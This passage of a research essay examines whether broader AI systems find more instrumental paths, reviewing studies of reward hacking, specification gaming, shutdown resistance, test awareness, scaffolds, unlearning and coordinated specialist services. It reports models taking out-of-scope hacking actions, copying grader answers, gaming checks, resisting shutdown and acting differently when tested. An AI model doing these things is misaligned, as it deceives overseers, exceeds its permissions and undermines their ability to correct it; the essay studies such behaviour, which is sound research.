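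AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident, in which AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July during one of its routine tests, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI attributes two of these to its own model, which was looking for a way into the simulated network. AISI considers the prompt a possible cause, because it named the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the internet. In the office tasks, too, a vague policy more than tripled the number of shortcuts.

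Minor violations are common in such tests. Every model that AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The trends side by side

| Evidence | What differed between the systems | Result | What it mainly measured |
|---|---|---|---|
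| Office tasks | Model and developer | From 0 to 17%, with no clear link to capability | Choice |
| OLMo-3 over time | Stage of training | 25%, then 46%, then 12% | Proposals in text |
| OLMo-3 by size | 7 or 32 billion parameters | 12% for the smaller final model, 22% for the larger | Proposals in text |
| SpecBench | General capability | Smaller gaps in stronger models | Task exploits and faulty programs |
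| AISI's attack simulations | Successive OpenAI models | 0%, then 6.3%, then 29.2% | Discovery, execution and choice together |
| OpenAI's scope tests | Two of the same models | 48% for the older, 0% for the newer | Choice |
| Zero Energy | Successive OpenAI models | No successes for the oldest, success in every completed run for the newer two | Discovery and execution |

Much of the disagreement disappears when finding a path, carrying it out and choosing to take it are considered separately. Newer models do better on tasks that require a path that is hard to find. When the path is easy to see, how often models take it depends on the developer, the wording of the rules and whether honest work can succeed. This fits Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it pursues.

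AISI's attack simulations are harder to interpret because they combine all three. If GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, it may have lacked the idea, the skill or the inclination. The rise from zero to 29.2 per cent could reflect greater ability with no change in propensity, or training that rewards success more strongly. To separate these explanations, AISI would need to ask each model to list possible routes, then instruct it to carry one out, and compare both results with its unprompted behaviour.

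The successive OpenAI models differ in many undisclosed ways, probably including their training data, their reinforcement learning and how long they reason. The table does not show what would happen if a developer improved one model's competence in law or chemistry while leaving its skill in computer security unchanged.

### The quality of the wider evidence

Earlier experiments do not settle the question either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape human control. Three reviewers rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered that property fully and would generalise beyond the experiment. They judged overall that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the strength and direction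 of the evidence and does not estimate probability.

Six of the eight properties received that grade, including self-preservation, reward hacking and strategic deception. Autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running, was graded speculative because the evidence was contradictory. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was graded weakly implausible. Under stricter scoring, self-preservation and reward hacking would also drop to speculative.

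Self-preservation is the property closest to a classic convergent path, and its grade is based on two studies. One put 16 models in crises in which a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. In the other, the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about a threat to the model's values. Neither study tested less conspicuous strategies, such as gathering resources long before any threat appears.

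Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours striking positive results. They think this makes their modest conclusion more secure, because even studies chosen this way did not provide strong evidence. But they searched only up to August 2025 and covered models released by mid-2025, so the review predates the Astra models and the attack on Hugging Face.

The review touches on breadth by counting generality as one component of agency. The three studies of agency show models completing tasks without help, mostly in programming and other technical fields. Uuk and colleagues accept these as evidence of agency in narrow domains, but regard agency in very different domains as an inference that none of the studies tested.

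## Can breadth be separated from tools, compute and training?

A broad system usually differs from a specialised one in more than breadth. It may also have more tools, more time to reason and a different kind of training, any of which could lead it to more instrumental paths. These confounders can produce a difference in the number of paths found even if breadth has no effect, or hide an effect that breadth does have.

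Most available measurements compare general models with one another, and many concern specification gaming rather than convergent paths. They indicate how large a gap each confounder can create, but those gaps can't simply be subtracted from the difference between a general system and a specialised one.

### Tools and permissions

Extra tools can make a system look better at finding instrumental paths, because a system can't act through an account it doesn't have. Giving two systems equal access can also hide a difference between them, because if neither can reach anything useful, neither will find a path, even if one knows much more.

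In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models the same tools: a command line, a Python interpreter and the ability to read and write files. The models had 15 minutes per task and no internet access. They could complete the tasks honestly or take shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or inventing a result. Two Claude models never took a shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9 per cent of cases, a range that differences in tools can't explain.

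Permissions still mattered. In one task, a model had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain identifiers, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 noticed a folder that contained the grader's own list and copied the answers in two steps. With that folder out of reach, o3 did the search. Thaman tested four such defences across all the models:

| Change to the environment | Exploit rate | Reduction |
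|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Access to fewer files | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Protected grading files and stricter format checks | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| All four together | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The 87.7 per cent reduction therefore comes from more than tighter access. It also cannot be divided among the four defences, because their separate reductions add up to 131 per cent. The models' task success barely changed, falling from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. If an experimenter tested one system in the original environment and an identical one in the defended environment, they would find an eightfold difference in exploits even though the systems were equally broad.

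### Scaffolds

A scaffold that discards a model's notes makes long plans harder, so it could hide a broad model's advantage in finding instrumental paths that span several domains. A scaffold built for one model could give that model an advantage that doesn't come from breadth.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model with two scaffolds. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the first and 99.9 per cent with the second. These two scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap remains when the setting is the same:

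| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scaffold also changes how much reasoning appears to matter. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 percentage points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the other. Results from only one harness would therefore be misleading about how much inference compute helps with the other.

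OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how such a gap can arise. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI benefits from high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

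Comparing models run on different harnesses can badly distort the gap between them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for Sol. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which Sol had used, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so it still led by 55 points rather than 92.

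On other tasks, the scaffold has little effect on results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in results, compared with 2.7 per cent for models and 0.3 per cent for scaffolds. But one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another, so with a fixed token budget it could score lower in the less efficient scaffold.

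The evidence for large effects is uneven as well. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites drops from 68 to 34 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 46 to 12 per cent for GPT-5 when only the scaffold changed. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks out of 15 with its worst scaffold than with its best. But in the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6's result changed by two tasks out of 15 when it was rerun with identical settings, so part of a four-task gap may be noise.

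The most important question when comparing systems is whether their ranking stays the same when the scaffold changes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured this across 22 benchmarks, using a reliability score from 0 to 1 that gives the share of variation in results due to lasting differences between the things ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for a model together with its scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the model alone.

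More tasks can't fully solve this problem. Let *M* be the variance due to lasting differences between models, and *S* the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better than others. With *a* scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the highest possible reliability is

*M* / (*M* + *S*/*a*)

If *M* and *S* are equal, this ceiling is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. An experiment that runs every system in a single scaffold may therefore rank them wrongly, no matter how many tasks it includes.

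Scaffolds may affect a system's capabilities more than its choices. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) gave six models the same safety questions in four configurations. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), the effect on measured safety was small when the question format stayed the same. Because these were benchmark questions, the result may not carry over to agents that have to find a path by exploring.

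### Inference compute

More computation gives a system more chances to find a path. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A system with a 2 per cent chance of success per attempt has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A system with a 10 per cent chance per attempt has a 41 per cent chance in five attempts. The first system looks twice as good, although each of its attempts is a fifth as likely to succeed. With five attempts each, the first system would have a 10 per cent chance and the second 41 per cent.

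Equal budgets remove that distortion but create another when counting distinct paths, because the size of the budget can determine which system finds more. Suppose a broad system can find ten paths, each with a 2 per cent chance per attempt, and a deep specialist can find four, each with a 10 per cent chance. After five attempts, the specialist has found 1.6 paths on average and the broad system 1.0. The broad system overtakes at the 23rd attempt, and after 100 it has found 8.7 on average, while the specialist has found all four of its paths.

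The formula also fails when attempts are not independent. A 2 per cent success rate might mean that a system always succeeds on one task in 50 and never on the rest. In that case, the system would still solve only 2 per cent of the tasks after 100 attempts at each.

A system can also spend computation on longer reasoning. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight tests of specification gaming, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the model can game the test by inventing a summary that passes the automatic check. In another, a customer service program can choose to send its rating link only to customers who seem satisfied.

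All six models tested at different reasoning settings gamed more with high effort than with low. For some, high effort meant 16,000 tokens of reasoning and low effort 2,480. The increase was weak, and in three cases the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one test in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with high effort. Longer reasoning may help a model notice a shortcut, but it also gives the model time to decide against taking it.

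### Training method

If developers reward a broad system for high scores and train a specialised one to imitate people, the broad system may exploit more loopholes because of its training rather than its breadth. If they instead reward the specialised system for high scores and train the broad one to imitate people, the difference in training may hide an effect of breadth.

The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in Thaman's benchmark is close to a natural experiment. The two models share an architecture and pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text), so they started with the same range of knowledge. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. Thaman acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate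 reinforcement learning, because all of the models' later training differs.

The gap appears in all four families of tasks, but this agreement is weak evidence because the family rates can't come from simple counts of exploits. V3's rates in the four families are between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. The published confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 observations per model, or roughly 70 per family, and a single exploit in 70 would be 1.4 per cent. The overall gap is still too large for this problem to overturn.

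Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming increased in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a 100 per cent increase could mean a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. The increase from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 was 56 per cent, far smaller than the 23-fold gap in Thaman's benchmark, which involved R1-Zero rather than R1. The size of the training effect therefore depends heavily on the exact model and the test.

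On average, gaming also rose more in the programming tests (301 per cent) than in the others (43 per cent). The developers had trained all these models on mathematics and programming problems, and some on a wider range of tasks. An experimenter who tested only programming could mistake the effect of recent training for a general difference between systems.

The smallest increase was between the versions of OLMo-3-32B-Think from before and after its final stages of training. Alparslan and colleagues found that this model gave instrumental answers less often after the same stages. The two studies used different tests and scoring methods, but together they suggest that training can increase specification gaming while reducing proposals to gain resources or avoid shutdown. If so, exploit rates are a poor measure of how many convergent paths a model finds.

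Training can greatly increase gaming without adding any new domains. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a programming model on problems whose automatic tests had known flaws. Its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 per cent, while its score on a complete set of tests peaked at 49 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent. By the end, about 65 per cent of its programs passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones.

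Beigi and colleagues also questioned saved versions of the model about a fixed set of programs. The model became better at identifying flaws in the tests before it began to exploit them often. When the researchers switched to a reward based on the complete tests, the exploits became rare, but the model could still identify the flaws. The exploits returned when the researchers restored the flawed reward. In this case, training changed how often the model exploited flaws much faster than it changed the model's ability to identify them.

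### Depth

A task that is easy for a deep specialist may be hard for a shallow generalist. The generalist then has more to gain from a shortcut, and its extra exploits may come from weaker skill at the task rather than wider knowledge. Blocking the official route in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' office tasks has a similar effect.

Thaman tested this by making the honest work harder while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution needed 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero and from zero to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates also jumped when models had to complete five linked tasks in a row. Only in the fifth task does the grader use data the model can't see, so the model can no longer check that its honest work is right.

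Low skill can also hide a difference, because some exploits are difficult. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that models without reasoning training often struggled to make progress in the more complicated tests, such as the one with the missing article. Such a model scores low on gaming because it is less capable in general.

Matching two systems on honest success would remove much of this problem, but they would still differ in other ways. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 per cent of Thaman's standard tasks and o3 completed 87.9 per cent, yet their exploit rates were zero and 11.8 per cent. Breadth is also hard to measure well enough to match or vary. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a ranking of models across diverse work has a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number of tasks come from nine.

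### Prompt wording

Instructions affect only systems that can follow them. An instruction not to interfere with a shutdown may completely change a language model's behaviour, but a chess engine can't read it. The same prompt can therefore create or remove a difference between the two systems.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added short instructions to the prompts of InstrumentalEval. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters gave instrumental answers 81.7 per cent of the time when told to finish the objective without interruption, and 2.8 per cent of the time when told to be transparent and accept human overrides. The rate changed less in the version not trained to follow instructions, from 60.0 to 25.4 per cent.

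The wording can also affect which model gives more instrumental answers. Under the first instruction, the 30-billion-parameter model gave more than the 4-billion-parameter model from the same family (81.7 against 71.8 per cent). Under the second, it gave slightly fewer (2.8 against 4.2 per cent). The second gap is only about one answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against interpreting differences of a few points. Still, changing the instruction nearly eliminated a ten-point difference between the models.

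Such results are hard to interpret, as a dispute over shutdown shows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

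When the prompt included an instruction to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that the instruction applied even if a shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argued that unclear instructions explain the behaviour. Thorstad reports that they told three leading models exactly how to comply, by continuing to request the next problem, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model.

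These results are good evidence against a strong wish to survive, but instrumental convergence doesn't require such a wish. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems is taking an instrumental path, just like the chess robot that stays plugged in to win games. Clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding about what the user wants, or they might lead a model to give up a path it still recognises as useful. The measured resistance would be zero in both cases.

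A specialised maths program would also show no resistance, because it would not understand the notice. It would have failed to discover the path, while GPT-5 under clear instructions probably discovered the path and chose not to take it. Comparing only their behaviour would not reveal this difference.

### Awareness of being tested

A system with wide knowledge may recognise a test and behave better during it. A narrow program usually can't, although Ofria's digital organisms evolved a similar ability. Suppose a general model recognises 40 per cent of tests and never takes shortcuts in those, but takes shortcuts in 20 per cent of the rest. Its measured rate is 12 per cent, so a specialised system with a steady rate of 15 per cent would look worse. Recognising a test could also make a model take more shortcuts, if it concludes that the point is to find a way around the rules.

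Researchers can measure only part of this awareness. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues searched their models' text for remarks about being tested and found extremely few. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sorting a user's e-mails when it suggested that it might be in an evaluation. But most developers reveal only part of their models' reasoning. The researchers also cite an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally to suppress signs that it recognised a test. In some cases, the altered model was more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. The small number of remarks is therefore little reassurance that the models behaved as they would outside a test.

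### Total and direct effects

Equalising a confounder works only if it is separate from breadth, and tool use is not. Using accounting software well requires knowledge of invoices, and making good use of an e-mail account requires knowledge of people. Removing every tool that only the broad system can use makes the comparison more even, but may also remove the effect under study.

Giving two systems the same tools at the start doesn't ensure that their tools stay equal either, because a system may build part of its own scaffold. Astra did this in a further test on ARC-AGI-3, where it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, ARC Prize observed it write a program to find routes, then add others to handle combat and predict patrols.

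Two definitions help here. The total effect of breadth is the change in the number of paths when a system becomes broader and everything that follows from its breadth changes too. The direct effect is the change when the system becomes broader but some other factor, such as its skill with tools, stays at a fixed level. In symbols, let *Y*(*b*, *t*) be the number of paths found by a system with breadth *b* and tool skill *t*. If *t* normally rises from *t*₀ to *t*₁ as *b* rises from 0 to 1, then

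total effect = *Y*(1, *t*₁) − *Y*(0, *t*₀)

direct effect at skill *t* = *Y*(1, *t*) − *Y*(0, *t*)

Suppose a narrow and a broad program for the shop would find these numbers of paths:

| | Low tool skill | High tool skill |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow program | 4 | 5 |
| Broad program | 6 | 10 |

If a narrow program finds 4 paths with low tool skill and 5 with high tool skill, and a broad program finds 6 and 10, the effect of breadth depends on how tool skill is handled. When narrow programs normally have low tool skill and broad ones have high tool skill, the total effect of breadth is 10 − 4 = 6 paths. The direct effect is 6 − 4 = 2 paths if both programs have low tool skill and 10 − 5 = 5 if both have high tool skill, because good tool use adds more paths for the broad program. A study therefore has to state the level at which it held tool skill fixed.

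In practice, an owner who replaces a narrow program with a broad one also gets the additional tool skill, and so needs to know the total effect, which includes all six extra paths. The direct effect is of theoretical interest because it shows whether knowledge of more domains opens paths beyond those that come from better tool use. A direct effect of zero would weaken the argument about combining knowledge, but the broad program would be no safer, since the owner would still face every path it found.

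The other confounders can be divided in the same way:

| Factor | What an experimenter can set separately | What may follow from breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Which tools and accounts a system has | How well it uses them |
| Scaffold | The starting software and memory | Whether it can build new tools |
| Inference compute | The number of attempts and length of reasoning | How much it gains from them |
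| Training | Which behaviour earns a reward | What it learns from data in many domains |
| Depth | The difficulty of the task | Skill carried over from related domains |
| Prompt wording | The instructions | How well it understands them |
| Test awareness | How realistic the test looks | Whether it can recognise a test |

A study estimating the total effect should equalise the items in the middle column and let those on the right vary. A study estimating the direct effect also has to hold at least one item on the right fixed. Hardy and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they treat a good match between model and scaffold as useful information for someone choosing a complete system, but as error for someone ranking the models alone.

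Training is the hardest factor to separate from breadth. Developers make a model broader largely by training it on more domains, and each new domain brings its own examples and rewards. A new set of customer service tasks might teach a model both about refunds and to please whoever gives the ratings. An experimenter could use the same scoring method in every domain, but that method can be easier to exploit in some domains than in others.

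The existing comparisons don't separate the effect of breadth from the effects of tools, compute and training. The successive OpenAI models also differ in training, and the engine in the chess study had no access to the files.

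## How specialised is a specialised system, alone or in a group?

A fairer test of breadth than the chess study would need a specialised system that can read and act but is competent in only one domain. Developers can try to get one by training a model from scratch on one domain, by fine-tuning a general model (training it further on a small set of examples), by removing some of a general model's knowledge, or by restricting its tools. The resulting systems have very different amounts of general competence.

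### Training on one domain

In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) built Mini-Enedina, a small language model that analyses how rotating shafts bend and wear under load. It has 37.5 million parameters, while leading models have many billions. They trained it only on artificial problems solved by a numerical solver. On 6,000 new problems of the same kind, every answer had the right structure and passed an automatic check of its numbers. When they asked it about history, literature or general physics, it repeated itself and produced nothing coherent.

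Even this model may have abilities that apply beyond shafts. The problems are in Portuguese, and each solution includes a complete Python program. Programming is useful for many goals. Mini-Enedina may have learned only the patterns that programs about shafts share, but the questions from outside its domain did not test this.

Training on one domain also doesn't always produce the skill that developers want. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) show this in *On the creation of narrow AI* with puzzles about strings of ones and zeros. In a simple puzzle, the model has to say whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even. In a composite puzzle, it has to do the same for all 16 positions from four simple puzzles.

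Of 40 networks trained on the composite puzzle alone, none had learned it after two billion examples. Another 40 were trained on an equal mix of the composite puzzle and the four simple ones. Within the same total number of examples, 27 of these learned the composite puzzle, although it made up only a fifth of their training. They probably solved the four simple puzzles first and then combined the answers, so they never had to deal with 16 positions at once.

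If real skills build on each other in this way, a strong specialist may need broad training, which would also teach it other skills. Michaud and colleagues call their puzzles fairly contrived, though, and point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a large body of text. Leitão Filho and colleagues cite two highly competent specialised systems, AlphaFold 2 (which predicts protein structures) and GraphCast (which forecasts the weather). These are exceptions to Michaud and colleagues' claim that the most competent AI systems in any domain are now general ones. But the claim is a fair description of mathematics and programming, where a specialist trained from scratch might be too weak to match a general model in depth.

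### Fine-tuning and pruning

Most specialised language models are general models with some extra training. Leitão Filho and colleagues count this as a weaker form of specialisation than training from scratch. The extra training seems to leave most of the old knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that a little more training can restore the capabilities it hides. A general model that a shop has fine-tuned to answer e-mails therefore probably retains its knowledge of servers, payments and passwords.

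Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated domains. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe emergent misalignment as broad but much stronger on some questions than on others. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated test questions. They could also use the activity that a question produced before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. Both results suggest that narrow training acts on something the model already uses in many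 domains.

This makes fine-tuned models especially misleading examples of specialised systems. A fine-tuned model may have nearly as much knowledge as the original but be more or less likely to act on it. If it took fewer instrumental paths than the original, the cause could be this change in propensity rather than a loss of breadth.

Pruning, which deletes parts of a network, can leave unwanted skills recoverable. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of puzzles, then deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping the ability to solve one family. With a little more training, they could often recover some ability on the other family too, because the two skills shared neurons, though the result varied between networks. Pruning worked much better after extra training on the wanted puzzles with a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero, and the unwanted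 skill then did not come back.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, to specialise it in Python. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed to matter least for Python. So the model's knowledge of Python doesn't seem to be stored in a separate part that a developer could extract. They did not test what else the pruned models could do, so it is unclear whether pruning made the models narrower as well as smaller.

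### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes a subject from the data before training, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on general text, after removing documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. The models did badly on questions about that subject but matched an unfiltered model on unrelated ones. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what other safeguards could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much computation for a determined attacker, although good text on such a subject may be expensive to collect.

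Filtering can also work on single words and phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from otherwise ordinary documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but not of more distant subjects.

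A model is still general after a developer filters out one domain of twenty, because it can combine the remaining 19 as before. A filter would have to remove nearly everything to produce a specialist, and that would amount to training on one domain from scratch.

A model can also make up for missing knowledge by reading. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer to each question. Similarly, a program that had never learned about payments might follow a payment service's manual. But the researchers supplied the right passage, so they did not test whether a model would know what to look for. Someone who has never heard of cloud computing is unlikely to search for a server to rent. Filtering may therefore hinder discovery more than execution, at least in a system with a search tool.

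Filtering training data probably does less to change what a system chooses, since a model can be rude, for example, without any special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model after training. The main difficulty is that a model can stop giving answers it could still produce. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test of whether the knowledge is gone. Researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and then ask about the rest. If the knowledge were gone, this retraining should not bring back the other facts. The paper cites work by Deeb and Roger in which leading methods allowed more than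 88 per cent of the knowledge to return.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, directly compared unlearning with filtering. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, tried four ways to remove knowledge of biology, and measured how much biology text each model needed to catch up with an ordinary one.

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
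|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Confining biology to certain parameters, then deleting them | 92 million |

In the last of these methods, biology articles can update only a small set of parameters during training, and the developer sets those parameters to zero at the end. This method performed as well as the stricter filter without discarding any articles, but it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6 per cent.

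The gap between unlearning and filtering seems to grow with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens to undo their most thorough filter as to undo unlearning.

Unlearned knowledge can return by accident. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless text that contains none of the forgotten content tends to bring some of it back. A company that adapted an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore restore the model's knowledge of a domain without realising it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, while a leading method of suppressing knowledge after training quickly failed.

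Some newer unlearning methods do better. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), one variant stayed close to a model that had never seen the data throughout retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material. Retraining on a larger share might have restored more of what was forgotten. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) accept that fine-tuning weakens unlearning and suggest repeating the unlearning afterwards. They found that a developer could often apply the same change to the model again after further training, with little extra work. This helps only while the developer controls the model.

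### Restricting tools

A general model keeps all its knowledge when its use is restricted, so whether it then counts as specialised depends on the definition. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) calls a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. By this definition, a large language model behind a button marked "Translate" is specialised, because users can ask it only to translate.

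That definition is sensible for specifying or testing a service, but it doesn't suit a question about instrumental paths. The model behind the button may still know about servers and payments, and a document it has to translate may contain a password. Restrictions mainly affect whether a system can carry out a path. A model such as o3, which worked honestly in Thaman's benchmark once it could no longer access the grader's folder, could take the path again if someone restored its access.

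### Which systems count as narrow

In a comparison of broad and narrow systems, a system should count as narrow only if it does badly in other domains because it lacks the knowledge, and would still do badly in them after a little unrelated training.

| Method | What remains | Narrow for the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on one domain from scratch | Other skills contained in the domain's data, such as programming | Yes, if tests in other domains confirm it |
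| Fine-tuning | Probably most of the general model's knowledge | No |
| Pruning | An uncertain amount, some of it recoverable | Only if the other skills stay lost after retraining |
| Filtering out one subject | Every other subject | No, but narrower than before |
| Unlearning one subject | Every other subject, and often the removed one in hidden form | No |
| Restricting tools | All the knowledge | No |

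An unlearned model might still behave like a filtered one throughout an experiment if nothing in it brings out the hidden knowledge. But a few hours of extra training in using tools could bring that knowledge back without the experimenter noticing, so filtered models are a safer choice for studying what happens when a general system loses one domain.

### Many services instead of one agent

Even a truly narrow system may work as part of a group. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many task-specific services rather than one general agent. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services. Together, these bounded services would cover a general range of tasks. Michaud and colleagues cite his proposal to support the idea that narrow tools could reduce the risk of losing control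 of AI, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate by itself in the world.

Carlsmith's reply is that specialised systems, once coordinated, can act together as a general one. Suppose the shop replaces its e-mail program with three specialists. The first writes messages, the second orders and sets up servers, and the third pays invoices. None of them can rent a server, pay for it and explain the charge to the bookkeeper. But they share a message board, and the owner has told each of them to respond to certain kinds of message:

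1. The writing program posts a report that replies to customers are running a day late.
2. The server program treats any report of slow work as a request, orders a larger server and posts the invoice.
3. The payment program checks the format of the invoice, pays it and posts the receipt.
4. The writing program turns the receipt into a note that tells the bookkeeper about a routine charge.

The group has now gained computing power, which would help with almost any task. Each program did its ordinary job, and none of them represented the whole plan. If we count combinations of skills, eight one-skill specialists that exchange messages freely have the same 56 three-skill paths as one system with eight skills, but they have none if they can't exchange messages.

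A group of specialists can also be more reliable than a mediocre generalist. In the earlier example of a three-step path, the deep system succeeded 97 per cent of the time and the broad one 34 per cent. Suppose three specialists are as reliable as the deep system, but each hand-off between them succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. With two hand-offs, the group completes the path about 79 per cent of the time (0.97 × 0.9 × 0.9). Each hand-off would have to fail about two times in five before the group did worse than the broad system.

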